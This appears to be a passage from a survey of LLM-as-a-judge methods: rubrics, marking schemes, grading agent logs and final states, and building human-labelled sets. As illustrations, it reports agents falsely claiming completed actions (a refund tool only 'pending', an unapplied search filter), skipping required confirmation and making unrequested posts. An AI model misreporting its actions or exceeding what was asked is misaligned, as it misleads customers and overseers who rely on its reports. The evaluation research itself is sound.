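Several references are also useful when a problem has a few distinct solutions, as in mathematics. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that a multi-step process with a set of candidate solutions grades proofs much better than a judge that grades in one step. Both the extra steps and the extra solutions may have contributed to the improvement.

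*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) goes further by sorting the reference solutions for each problem by approach. It matches each proof to the approach it follows and grades it with a rubric written for that approach, so an algebraic proof doesn't lose marks for lacking the steps of a geometric one. On 90 human-graded proofs, scores from one run of an open model, Nemotron, correlated with the human scores at 0.563, and the average of five runs correlated at 0.726. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the sorting helped.

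### Lists of required points

A list of required points tells the judge what a good answer must contain without fixing its wording. For a summary of the shop's returns policy, it might be:

- Gives the 30-day limit.
- Explains that items must be unworn.
- Doesn't promise free return postage.

Such a list can catch omissions, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure. It also doesn't penalise an extra true sentence. The judge still needs the policy to check anything that isn't on the list.

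*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on grading German law essays, cites encouraging results for DeCE, a method that takes criteria from the reference answer and scores precision and recall separately. On legal questions, DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with expert judgments, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave each answer a single score.

Yes-or-no criteria seem to work best. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) provides 2,593 criteria for grading long research reports. Judges' macro-F1 against human marks was 0.72–0.76 when each criterion was either met or not, but 0.53–0.57 when partial credit was possible. Some of this drop is expected, because matching a person's choice is harder with three options than with two.

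A model can draft a grading rubric, but people should check it. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model drafted rubrics for grading changes to software. With these drafts, the judge's kappa against human graders was only 0.38. Agreement improved considerably after experts corrected the drafts' mistakes and removed unnecessary requirements.

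More source material doesn't always produce a better rubric. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a test based on detective cases, compared several ways of grading answers automatically. The best method used a rubric that an LLM had written from the question, a model answer and some graded examples, without the full solution to the case.

Agreement between judges is a poor test of whether a rubric works. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a method for clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured agreement between three LLM judges grading Thai bar-exam essays. Agreement was 0.77 when they had the grading rules and a model answer, 0.57 without the rules, and 0.47 without the model answer. Agreement between human examiners who had both was only 0.36.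 The shared material made the judges more consistent, but that doesn't mean their grades were more accurate than the examiners'.

### Marking schemes

A marking scheme lists what an answer must contain and how many points each part is worth, often with rules for partial credit and deductions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a competition problem worth 7 points. A proof gets 1 point for simplifying the problem, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing a consequence and 2 for proving a lemma by either of two methods. A proof that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3 points.

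To test how much a marking scheme helps, experts scored 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Six LLM judges then scored the same proofs with different material in the prompt. The table shows the average distance in points between the judges' scores and the experts', so lower is better.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
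|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. One likely reason is that a reference solution shows a complete proof but not how many points an incomplete one should get. When o3 was given only the problem and the proof, it overscored the weakest proofs (those scoring 0–2) by an average of 1.7 points.

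Five of the six judges did slightly better with the scheme alone than with the scheme and reference together, although most of the differences are within the margin of error. Adding the reference made all six judges more generous, whereas on the news summaries it made the judge harsher, so the explanation about missing facts doesn't apply to proofs.

The best instructions depended on the judge. The strongest judge, o3, did better when it could credit valid alternatives to the scheme's steps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme strictly.

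These results probably overstate how much a marking scheme helps a judge, because the experts had used the same schemes to score the proofs. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its scores moved further from the experts'. It is reasonable for the judge and the experts to share a scheme if it contains the rules a team wants to apply, but someone has to decide on those rules first. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them sound.

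Newer judges gained less in a smaller test. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, made by inserting errors into correct solutions to six olympiad problems. It measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Without a reference or marking scheme, the best judge reached 0.53. With both, the judges improved by an average of only 0.06, and all stayed below 0.70. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other.

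The small gain is surprising, because the judge could in principle find many of the errors by comparing two nearly identical texts. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models like these often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

Another option is to keep a single reference but allow departures from it. Al Zubaer and colleagues give their judges a reference solution for each law essay and tell them to accept only legally sound differences. The judge must again rely on its own legal knowledge to decide whether a difference is sound.

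In their checks, the reference solution scored 100 out of 100 when submitted as an answer, and a solution to a different case scored 0. They note that these are easy cases. On essays by Claude Opus 5, the best writer tested, the three judges' average scores ranged from 70 to 90. A team that uses a reference this way should have people read some of the good answers that depart from it, because the reference helps the judge least on those.

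## What does a judge need in order to grade an agent's actions?

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. The log of its run usually contains the conversation, the tool calls and what each tool returned. With the log and the policy, a judge can answer many questions about the run, but it often can't tell whether the agent made the right decision.

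Suppose a customer contacts the shop 40 days after delivery because the sole of a shoe has split. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days but refunds manufacturing faults for a year. Under its policy, the agent must also get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. The agent looks up the order and immediately calls the refund tool for $80. The tool returns "pending approval", but the agent tells the customer, "I've refunded $80 to your card."

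| Question | What settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent call the refund tool? | The log | Yes |
| Does its message match the tool's output? | The log | No, the refund was still pending |
| Did it get the customer's confirmation first? | The log and the policy | No |
| Can the shop refund a fault after 40 days? | The policy | Yes |
| Did this shoe have a manufacturing fault? | An inspection of the shoe, or an expert's verdict | Not in the log |

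If the warehouse later finds that the customer wore the shoe out, the refund was a mistake, though it may have been reasonable given what the agent knew. The shop may therefore want separate labels for whether the decision was reasonable at the time and how it turned out. Some policies also leave room for discretion, such as goodwill refunds for regular customers, and labels for those cases must come from someone who knows how the shop uses that discretion.

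### Checking the log against the policy

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide the checks that need only observed context into four comparisons:

- What the agent says it did, against its tool calls.
- The data it reports, against the tools' outputs.
- Its actions, against the policy.
- Its statements about the policy, against the policy.

The refund agent passes the first check and fails the second and third. A program can do the simplest checks, such as searching the log for a refund call and comparing the amounts. A judge is more useful when wording matters, such as deciding whether "fine, whatever" counts as confirmation.

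Having the right material doesn't guarantee a right verdict. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three data scientists review 1,131 complaints that judges made about single steps in agents' runs. For each step, the judge saw the agent's instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. These are the results for runs in a simulated shop:

| Judge | Complaints | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error at that step |
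|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |

Qwen's complaints were sound most often, but GPT-OSS with high effort made more sound complaints (217 against 129), so Qwen must have missed errors that GPT-OSS found. The reviewers looked only at steps that a judge had flagged in these runs, so the study can't show how many errors all the judges missed.

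A program and a judge can also reach very different verdicts from the same log. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a program that checks whether tool outputs support an agent's answer with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that read the full log. Their verdicts matched on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but kappa was only 0.09. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. These figures imply that the program rejected about 76 of the 123 answers the judge accepted, so the judge wasn't simply stricter. Finding out which one was wrong would require human labels.

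Long logs also make grading harder. In *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), people wrote questions about agents' logs and made sure that each log contained clear evidence for the answer. GPT-5.2 still answered only 72% of them correctly.

### Checking the final state

Some tests of agents don't need a judge because they check what the agent changed. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and can read and change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a goal state that people prepared in advance.

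In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the two amounts the customer asked about. How it conducts the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the grade.

The final-state check acts as ground truth because people have already made the difficult judgment. They wrote each task so that the customer's wishes and the shop's policy allow only one outcome, so the program only has to check for an exact match. The goal database state is in effect a reference answer, and like any reference answer it can be wrong. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never completed.

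In the split-shoe case, a test designer could decide that the fault is genuine and make an $80 refund the goal state. A live shop has no goal state when the customer writes in, although the warehouse's inspection may supply one later.

A final-state check can reject valid routes to the goal. If the customer with the split sole happily accepts a replacement pair, a check for a refund will fail the agent. Checks on an agent's written answer can also reject correct responses. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that named the park. Pisupati and colleagues give a similar example from a coding test, where an agent lost credit for rounding prices to two decimal places although the task hadn't specified a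 precision.

How often official rules reject successful runs depends on the test. On AgentRewardBench's web tasks, the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.2% for phone tasks from AndroidWorld. The rules were better at avoiding the opposite error, which is passing a failed run. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' passes on the web tasks and 98.6% on the phone tasks.

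A correct final state can also hide a bad process. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the policy. Two later studies suggest that such cases are common:

- *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that got full marks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An automatic checker found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them.
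- Cao and colleagues found violations in 27–78% of the successful τ-bench runs, depending on the agent and domain. They also counted failures to answer the customer's questions or respect stated preferences.

Some of the violations may have been trivial, so neither percentage measures harmful errors alone. In Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents tested.

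If the right outcome is to refuse a refund, the database should stay the same, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. The shop would also need to check what the agent told the customer.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tests of tool use and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). The errors included wrong goal states and overly strict comparisons in tests graded by programs, and credit for tasks the agent hadn't completed in tests graded by LLM judges.

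Their own test combines the two methods. A program first checks the facts, such as whether a record changed, and a judge then assesses qualities that a program can't check well, such as clear communication. The judge can't overrule a failed fact check, so the test would catch the refund agent's false "I've refunded $80", provided that someone had written a check for the refund's status. It would also reject a valid outcome if a check were too narrow. The combined verdicts matched the experts' on 95.5% of runs.

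### How often do judges agree with experts?

For AgentRewardBench, six experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 judges, mainly by precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs.

Later studies mostly report better results, though their measures differ. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs by phone agents, each labelled by two to four people. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people carrying out long computer tasks, then created failures by pairing a recording with a slightly different instruction. For example, one instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon.

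| Test | Items | What the best judge saw besides the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, web tasks | 1,302 | The agent's reasoning and actions, and the text of the final page | 69.8% precision |
| Wang and colleagues, phone tasks | 931 | The actions and 48 screenshots | 90.9% accuracy |
| AgentHorizon, harder computer tasks | 528 | All screenshots and actions, which it could search with tools | 80.9% balanced accuracy |

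The judge in the last row, GPT-5.5, rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings but also 28% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on the easier tasks was 92.6%. The harder set consists of items that three other models often misjudged, so it isn't a typical sample. The mismatches are also near misses by people, so they don't include the loops and crashes that agents produce.

The highest agreement comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), another test of computer use. Three annotators scored 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 runs the judge had accepted, they rated 475 fully successful and the other five partly successful. Of the 480 it had rejected, they rated 25 fully successful.

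Better judges may explain some of the rise in precision since 2025, but precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. Suppose a judge accepts 83% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones. Its precision is 70% if 30% of runs succeed, and 85% if half do. A shop should therefore measure precision on its own agent's runs instead of relying on a published figure.

High precision isn't enough for comparing agents either. Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and judging method, and those with higher balanced accuracy ranked the agents more like people did (a correlation of 0.87). Precision was uncorrelated with how closely the rankings matched (0.00). A judge can get high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, which may penalise some agents more than others.

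The experts' labels also depend on what the experts saw. In *Counsel*, the reviewers could read the whole run, including steps after the one the judge had assessed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), annotators got exactly the same instructions, completion criteria and list of database changes as the judge. The second design is a fairer test of the judge's reasoning, but the annotators can't notice errors that don't show up in this material.

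### Which parts of the run should the judge see?

The judge needs the user's instruction above all. Without it, one judge in the AgentHorizon study accepted 98.9% of recordings in both the correct and mismatched groups. The rates had to be about equal because both groups contain the same recordings.

Even with the instruction, the judges had the most trouble identifying harmful side effects. In one case, the recording showed the requested project update but also an unrequested post to a company-wide channel, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the agent's work. The judge may look for evidence that the requested work was done and overlook everything else. A shop could ask separately whether the agent changed anything the customer hadn't requested.

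The agent's own reasoning is risky evidence. In one AgentRewardBench run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row but wrote that it had the right product, and the judge believed it. In another run, the agent tried and failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. The judge should likewise check a statement such as "I've refunded $80" against the tool's output.

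On average, though, the agent's reasoning didn't lower the accuracy of the judges Wang and colleagues tested. With three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and left Qwen's at 84.0%. With 48 smaller screenshots and no reasoning, GPT-5-mini reached 90.8%, so a fuller record of what happened can replace the agent's account of it.

The final screenshot alone is often not enough. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 83.8% with only that screenshot, partly because some agents complete a task and then move to another screen. Adding more screenshots helped up to a point, but shrinking them to fit 192 into the same space lowered accuracy to 86.7%. Some changes, such as a setting that takes effect in the background, may not appear in any screenshot, so the judge needs access to the system's state to check them.

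Extracting the relevant evidence first can bring a judge much closer to human verdicts. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested this on agents that operate graphical interfaces. The same judge's agreement with people was 58–72% when it saw raw screenshots and 89–97% when it was given evidence extracted from them. Some disagreements remained about what counts as evidence. In one case, a person and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while two other judges required the city's own alerts page. A team has to specify which sources are acceptable in its instructions to the judge.

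Letting the judge use tools to inspect the recording of a run has mixed results. In the AgentHorizon study, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the harder tasks rose from 68.6% to 80.9% with these tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Judging each step separately may not help. *iOSWorld* (2026) reports that, on 128 phone-agent runs, a judge of whole runs agreed with people better than a step-by-step judge, which was too lenient.

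### When a system acts on the judge's reports

Many systems send the judge's criticisms back to the model and ask it to try again. This can make the output worse if the judge does not have the material the output had to follow.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on written responses, not agents' actions. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a specific format. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reported what was wrong, the original model revised its response, and the program checked the result.

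| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the prompt | 88% |
| The program's list of requirements that the response had failed | 90% |

The reports from the judge without the prompt did harm by leading the models to make unnecessary changes. After receiving these reports, the models fixed 90 failed requirements but broke 331 that they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and edits aimed at something else broke the other 146.

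A judge that can't even see the request is an extreme case. In a more realistic follow-up on 300 responses, the judge saw the request but not the specific requirements, as if a company had put them in a hidden system prompt. Its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, while an instruction to revise raised it by 6. The refund agent's judge would be in a similar position if it saw the conversation but not the shop's policy.

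With the judge that saw only the response, the share of requirements met across the same 300 responses fell from 85% to 73% after one round and to 68% after three. In a one-round test, acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10 points to 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the responses worse when it replaced Gemini as the judge that saw only the response.

Showing the judge the prompt prevented the harm, but its advantage over a plain instruction to revise was too small to be reliable. On school arithmetic problems, the plain instruction was the worst option, lowering the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. With Gemini's reports, the share was 86% even when the judge could see the problem. Telling the model which solutions were wrong according to the answer key raised the share from 88% to 91%. The models could check a word limit by rereading the prompt,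 but they had no similar reference for checking a finished calculation.

In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, once with rewards from AndroidWorld's own rules and once with rewards from each of three LLM judges. The agent trained with the rules eventually completed 54.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 45.4% for the best agent trained with a judge and 39.9% for the worst. Success was measured with the same rules, which probably favoured the agent trained on them. Even so, the most accurate judge produced a better agent than the other two judges did.

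## How is a small human-labelled set built, and how far can it be trusted?

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the human labels it is compared with. If staff mistakenly mark one of the bot's answers incorrect, a judge that rightly accepts the answer is counted as wrong. A careful labelling procedure prevents many such mistakes, but some remain even when experts do the labelling.

A reasonable procedure for the shop's support bot has six steps:

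1. Choose which of the bot's answers to label. How many depends on the precision the shop needs.
2. Read some other answers and write criteria for "correct" and "incorrect".
3. Have two people label a small pilot batch, then clarify the criteria wherever they disagreed.
4. Have at least two people label every chosen answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels.
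6. Use part of the set to tune the judge's prompt, and keep the rest unseen until the prompt is final.

### Choosing the outputs

A random sample represents ordinary traffic, but it contains few wrong answers if the bot is usually right. The shop's 200 answers included only 20 wrong ones. To find more wrong answers for the same effort, a team can use a form of stratified sampling, drawing separately from the answers the judge accepted and those it rejected. The team then needs to weight the results by the size of each group.

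Suppose the judge accepts 9,250 of 10,000 answers and rejects 750, and staff label 100 from each group.

| Judge's verdict | Labelled | Marked incorrect | Estimated incorrect in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 8 | 740 of 9,250 |
| Rejected | 100 | 40 | 300 of 750 |

The judge caught 40 of the 48 wrong answers in the labelled set, an apparent specificity of 83%. In the full traffic, it caught about 300 of 1,040 wrong answers, or 29%.

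*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sampling to check a DeepSeek judge that graded answers to financial questions. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, regraded 3,000 responses and disagreed with DeepSeek on 252. One author then labelled all 252, plus 252 cases on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses. A simple average over the labelled cases would have given about 77%, by giving the disputed cases far too much weight.

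The cases on which the two judges agreed were well worth labelling. The published figures imply that the human labeller rejected about 6% of these shared verdicts, and that the rejected ones make up more than half of DeepSeek's errors. A team that sends people only the cases on which the judges disagree would miss these errors.

The sample should also include outputs that never reached a user. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 texts, drawn from those the system served unchanged, served after revision or dropped. Without the dropped texts, nobody would notice if the judge started rejecting good ones. The sample is also weighted towards newer catalogue items, where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

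### Why criteria change as people read

People often discover what they want from an output only after seeing several bad ones. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners build checks for a system that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad while a tool proposed criteria and tests.

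Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most were. One practitioner twice marked an output bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

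This makes the process circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but find their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve the problem, since the criteria depended on what the model produced. A new model could change them again. The study was small, and each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show how long criteria keep changing on a real project.

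Later studies found similar changes. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people refined their criteria after reading outputs and often added criteria about formatting and readability. The paper raises the question of whether this is real learning or overfitting to the particular outputs they saw. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewing a chatbot's criteria made them more descriptive, but their edits stayed minor, partly because they couldn't immediately see how a change would affect the judge's scores.

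It makes sense for the shop to develop its criteria on answers that won't be in the final set. Staff might first mark an answer correct if it gives the right number of days, then find one that counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. If they add a rule about the starting date after labelling 80 answers, they have to reread those 80, or the set will contain labels made under two definitions of "correct".

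Some criteria are impossible to label, however carefully people read. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria they had collected as ambiguous or unverifiable. One kind required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source. The shop's criterion "gives the current return window" has the same fault unless it specifies the terms and the date.

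### Labelling independently and settling disagreements

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench in a way that illustrates the whole process well. For each of its 2,458 items, a labeller decides whether a research report or a coding agent's log meets one requirement. The researchers tried out several professional teams on a pilot set, chose the most accurate for each type of task, answered the teams' questions and updated the guidelines. The hired labellers and an internal group then each labelled the full set independently.

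The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81). That left about 236 disagreements, which Peng and colleagues resolved by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item, including both labels and the adjudication. Labelling a shop's short answers would take much less time than labelling agent logs that average 49,000 tokens.

Working independently matters because people influence each other. In SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, three experts scored the summaries in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts noticing things they had missed, and some from deferring to colleagues. A labeller who sees a judge's verdict could also defer to it, which would make the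 judge look more accurate than it is.

If adjudicators recheck only the items the labellers disagreed on, any mistake that both labellers made stays in the final set. Rechecking a random sample of the agreed items would give some idea of how common such mistakes are.

Tuning on part of the labelled set can change a judge a great deal. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model revised a judge's checklist after seeing which outputs people had passed or failed. The judge had failed one security report that people passed, because the draft checklist required items the report didn't need, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The revised checklist made such items optional, so that report could no longer serve as a fair test of the judge. Answers to the same customer question should also stay together, in either the tuning part or the test part.

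### Rare failures: the MagicSchool study

A random sample may contain no examples of a rare failure, and most of a judge's flags for that failure will be false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, a judge that catches every fault but also flags 1% of good answers will be right in only about 9% of its flags. Per 100,000 answers, it would raise 100 correct flags and 999 false ones.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had an extreme version of this problem. Each of its judges looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving unearned praise. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of evaluations, it did not confirm 94% of them.

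*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how a company recalibrated 21 deployed judges. A judge now flags a response only if it fails the response in every one of up to five runs. The team also chose the best model for each judge and softened many criteria, for instance by requiring a violation to be unambiguous or to dominate the response.

Changes like these could make a judge too lenient to notice failures, so the team tested the changed judges on two artificial sets. They used one, with 2,482 varied cases, to measure how often the judges raised flags. The other had 570 responses with planted severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. People reviewed every planted failure and dropped the borderline ones.

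| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that a review confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The improvement is probably real, because the number of flags fell by 98% while the number of confirmed failures rose. Its size is uncertain, because the team reviewed the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The team also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, with none held out for testing. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses, so the gain in precision gives little information about the subtler judges.

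The judges caught all 12 planted failures, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, at 95% confidence. The planted failures were deliberately obvious, and nobody labelled the cases that went unflagged, so the share of moderate failures the judges miss is unknown. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and wouldn't use the same settings for a system that blocks content in real time.

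The shop could plant wrong return windows in 30 answers to see whether its judge catches them. It should add real failures from customer complaints as they arrive, since invented mistakes tend to be easier to spot than real ones. It must leave the planted answers out of any estimate of how often the bot is wrong.

### When experts disagree

Agreement between experts can vary a lot within a single exam. Three examiners grading Thai bar-exam essays reached an agreement of only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* traces the low agreement to one of the three questions. Agreement was −0.34, which is worse than chance, on the five answers to that question, and 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two.

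Some of those five answers reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, and the official grading rules don't cover that case. One examiner gave such answers 1–2 points out of 10, while the other two gave 6–8. Averaging the scores would give about 5, which no examiner thought was right, and a majority vote would hide the stricter reading.

Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored these answers in or near the range of the majority, the two examiners who graded more generously, and none reproduced the strict reading. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority would therefore adopt the majority's answer to a legal question that nobody has decided. It would be better to ask the exam board to complete its rules, then regrade the answers.

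Medical labels show the same problem on a larger scale. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met set criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mainly borderline ones. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest physicians would barely reduce disagreement.

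Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Supplying missing information is therefore sensible, although it would remove only a small part of the disagreement. In the shop's case, two staff members may disagree about a refund because the delivery date is missing from the log.

The choice of labels can also cause disagreement. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had people compare 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one, so a clearer rule for ties would probably have helped more than extra labellers.

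In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, with a remarkably high average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. They may have agreed so closely because many of the responses were plainly bad, since all came from a small version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Two small LLM judges correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score, even though they gave identical scores in all three runs for more than 90% of responses. Noise in the human scores can't explain correlations this low, so the judges were at fault here.

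### How disagreement limits a judge's score

Even a perfect judge can't fully agree with imperfect labels. If a share *e* of correct-or-incorrect labels is wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 1 − *e* of them. A judge with accuracy *a*, whose mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', agrees with

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is 95% accurate would appear to be 86% accurate. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the labellers would look better than it is.

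If two labellers err independently, each at rate *e*, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of items. The 9.6% disagreement in RuVerBench would then mean that each group was wrong about 5% of the time, so a perfect judge compared with only one group would score about 95%. Mistakes that both groups made would lower that score further, but they would not show up in the calculation.

For numerical scores, Narayanan gives a ceiling on the correlation with the average of *k* raters. If *R*₁ is the correlation between two individual raters, the reliability of the average is

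*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁),

and the highest correlation a judge can expect is √*R*ₖ. For the experts' coherence ratings in SummEval, *R*₁ was 0.559. The ceiling is therefore 0.75 with one expert and 0.89 with three.

Comparing a judge with individual people is a useful check on such figures. Casu and colleagues scored each of five labellers against the other four, as they did the judges. The labellers' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, so people did little better on this task than the best judge, which reached 0.32. Casu and colleagues had excluded a sixth labeller for agreeing less with the rest, which probably raised the human figures somewhat.

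### Whose labels?

Narayanan argues that agreement with humans depends on both the judge and the particular group of people it is compared with. This can be tested on SummEval, where three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries with the same instructions. Narayanan compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups, averaging over four qualities such as coherence and relevance.

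| | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest judge (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Largest judge (32 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the group, against the rest | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A larger judge's ratings were much closer to the experts' but no closer to the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so their ratings weren't random. The experts' average ratings also barely correlated with the crowdworkers' ratings (0.01–0.07).

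The ceiling formula doesn't detect this problem because it measures whether raters are consistent, and they can be consistent about the wrong thing. It gives a maximum correlation of 0.91 with the crowd's coherence ratings, but the largest judge reached 0.03. The crowd's ratings depended on which article was summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, so they would be useless for choosing between systems.

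This striking result comes from a single dataset, and the two groups followed different procedures, since only the experts had a second round. It doesn't prove that the experts were right, but it is a good reason to report who labelled a set along with any agreement figure. A shop that uses temporary staff to label its data can't assume that its judge would agree equally well with the people who write the returns policy.

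### Errors in expert answer keys

Reference answers need checking too, and the faulty MT-Bench references were not an isolated case. Several recent audits found mistakes in keys that experts or programs had produced:

- FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The research organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).
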